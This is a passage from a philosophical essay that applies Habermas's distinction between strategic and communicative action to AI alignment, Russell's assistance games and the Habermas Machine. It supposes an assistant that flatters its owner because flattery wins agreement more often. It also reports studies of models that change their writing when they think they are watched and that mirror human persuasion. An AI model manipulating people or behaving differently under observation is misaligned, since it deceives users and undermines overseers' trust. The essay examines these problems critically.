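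Horkheimer and Adorno have recent defenders. Freyenhagen (2024), in *Why Professor Habermas would fail a class on "Dialectic of Enlightenment"*, imagines marking Habermas's essay as coursework. Freyenhagen also introduced the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory's special issue on the book, *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025). In it, Henry Pickford argues that the usual objections rely on too narrow a notion of reason, treating it as a logical calculator that works on propositions. Arvi Särkelä suggests that a performative contradiction is sometimes the right way to show something that can't be stated directly. *Rethinking the Critique of Instrumental Reason* (2006) argues that Habermas's changes to critical theory made the concept of instrumental reason less useful for criticizing injustice.

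These may be good defences of the book as something that changes its readers, but they are less useful for applying the critique to a machine. Anyone who faults Russell's machine for never judging ends implies that somebody can judge them, and should be able to say how. Sparks and Wright take their answer from Aristotle. Habermas's answer doesn't require people to agree on what a good life is, which makes it more attractive where they disagree.

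### Getting results and reaching understanding

Habermas distinguished two ways people deal with each other. In strategic action, a person tries to influence others to get a result. An introduction to Habermas from Tufts University gives threats and payments as examples. In communicative action, people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding, and each is prepared to give reasons for what they say.

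According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas held that every speaker claims that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it, and that she is sincere. The hearer can accept or reject each claim. If a woman warns a skater that the ice is thin, he can answer that it is thick, that she has no business telling him what to do, or that she only wants the pond to herself. She then owes him a reason. A liar depends on this practice, because the lie works only if the hearer believes the speaker is trying to reach an understanding.

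Habermas wanted to prove that strategic uses of language always depend on communicative ones, but most commentators think his arguments fail. Among them, Steinhoff claims that communicative rationality reduces to the instrumental kind, and Heath argues that instrumental and strategic action can't explain how people use language at all. Habermas also tended to assume that people who act strategically are selfish, and several critics have pointed out that they needn't be.

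A machine in one of Russell's assistance games is about as unselfish as an agent can be, since the only reward it pursues is the human's. But it still chooses what to say by the expected effects of saying it. Whether it acts strategically therefore depends on whether strategic action has to be selfish or only has to aim at a result.

### What a question is for

Suppose Ebenezer's assistant asks him whether it should cancel dinner with his nephew to make room for a business meeting. In an assistance game, the value of the question is how much Ebenezer's answer is expected to add to his utility, minus the trouble of answering. The machine treats his reply as evidence about his preferences. If he replies "Why do you ask?", the machine treats that as evidence too, and gives whatever response has the highest expected utility.

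In communicative action, the assistant would owe him a true answer to his question. It could ask him why the meeting matters more than his nephew, and he might find that he had no good reason. If he did have one, the assistant would have to change its view of the meeting as well as its estimate of what he wants.

The basic assistance game can't represent this exchange because the human's preferences in it never change. An argument about whether money is worth having can reveal Ebenezer's preferences but can't give him a reason to revise them. The later model by Carroll and colleagues lets preferences change, but it represents a change caused by a good argument and a change caused by flattery in the same way, as a move from one mental state to another. The machine would have to assess the argument to tell them apart.

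Russell could answer that a machine that had learned people's meta-preferences would give them honest reasons. It would do so because honesty satisfied those preferences, but Ebenezer might not care why it was honest.

### Would anyone notice the difference?

Sparks and Wright describe a woman called Emma, who gives money to people in need on some days and ignores them on others, without ever thinking about why. Both of their machines would help her reflect. The economic machine would try to discover what she really prefers, and the Aristotelian machine would try to teach her what is worth preferring, but their conversations with her might sound much the same for a while.

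The difference should appear when honest reasons are less likely to win agreement than something else. Suppose a machine is confident that a plan is worth 10 to its owner and that any refusal would be a mistake. If it explains the plan honestly, she agrees 70% of the time, for an expected utility of 7. If it flatters her, she agrees 90% of the time, for an expected utility of 9. Suppose also that being manipulated harms her, whether or not she finds out. The machine will be honest only if it rates that harm above 2, or above 200 if the plan is worth 1,000. A speaker who wanted to reach an understanding would give the honest explanation in both cases.

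An experimenter could raise the stakes and see whether the machine stays honest. If it becomes dishonest, it was acting strategically. The experimenter learns less if it stays honest, because a maximizer that assigned an enormous penalty to manipulation would also pass the test.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) proposes a related test of whether language models systematically change the form of what they write depending on who they think is watching, while the topic, task and content stay the same. It counts such behaviour as structurally consistent with strategic action, regardless of what happens inside the model. This makes Habermas's distinction measurable, but ordinary tact also meets the test. A doctor speaks differently to a colleague and to a frightened patient, and she may be sincere with both.

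A sincere manner is also poor evidence. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) simulated debates based on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. They compared the communicative aims of counter-arguments written by people and by language models, such as conveying knowledge, building trust or signalling similarity. They found that training models on human preferences leads them to mirror how people communicate, and warn that this could make people easier for the models to influence. Developers can therefore produce the outward signs of communicative action by optimizing for approval. A listener would have to press the model for reasons and check whether they were true.

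### Critical theorists on AI

Writers who apply critical theory to AI have mostly written about matters other than Russell's proposal. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, opens with Horkheimer and Adorno's remark that thought imitates the machine it has produced "so that it can finally be replaced by the machine." *AI Sprints* (2025) uses Horkheimer and Adorno's complaint about turning qualities into quantities to warn that scholarship done with language models may favour the kinds of knowledge a computer can process. IAI's *Relentless reason is our only weapon against the machines* draws on Adorno to argue that experiences requiring contemplation or ambiguity begin to look inefficient. All three are about what AI does to human thinking, which a machine could damage whether or not it was certain of its objective.

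Habermas's early work gave his followers little encouragement to say more about design. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, argues that Habermas tied technology so closely to instrumental action that he left it hardly any power to liberate people. *A decolonial critical theory of artificial intelligence*, which discusses Brazil and Latin America, is more hopeful and argues that digital technologies, including AI, could help make democracy more deliberative and egalitarian.

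In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the moral philosopher John Tasioulas criticizes an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists that has led much of AI ethics to aim at fulfilling human preferences as far as possible. Russell's first principle has the same aim. Tasioulas instead proposes a humanistic ethics that starts from what a flourishing life is and what people owe each other.

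### Building deliberation into machines

Some writers have tried to turn Habermas's ideas into a design. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that AI shouldn't become a "sovereign optimizer of human society". It regards the usual question of which values an AI should hold as a refinement of strategic action. It proposes instead a mediator that helps people understand each other by expressing one person's view of a situation in a form another can process. This leaves people to judge ends, so the machine needs no theory of the good. But a mediator still decides what to emphasize when it translates, and the people it mediates between may be unable to check those decisions.

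The LessWrong forum proposal *habermasian alignment* would have developers specify how a machine must deliberate and justify itself, rather than what it must value. It gives three reasons: people share no single utility function, very advanced systems will reach conclusions that people can't evaluate, and values fixed in code can't adapt as societies change. Another forum proposal, *The Ideal Speech Situation as a Tool for AI Ethical Reflection*, starts from Habermas's picture of a conversation that everyone can join on equal terms and where only the better reason counts. The hope is that machines could develop the ability to communicate ethically, so that people wouldn't have to control them from outside.

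Both proposals have a difficulty with training. The first calls communicative rationality an "alignment objective". If developers reward a model for justifying itself well, they need a score for justification, and the model will learn whatever raises the score. Dönmez and Falenska's results suggest how such a model might behave.

Other researchers make smaller claims for conversation. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) works out ideal norms for conversation between people and machines, and suggests using them to align conversational agents. It considers the different kinds of discussion these agents take part in. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that robust alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. If this is right, a machine that only watches people could never be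 robustly aligned with them, though one that talked to them might still treat every answer as data.

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a working system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the winner of a simulated vote. The members then criticize the winning draft, and the system revises it. Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators more than half the time. The system chooses its words by predicted approval, which looks strategic in Habermas's terms. But the members can still reject a statement and say what is wrong with it, and they do any judging of ends.
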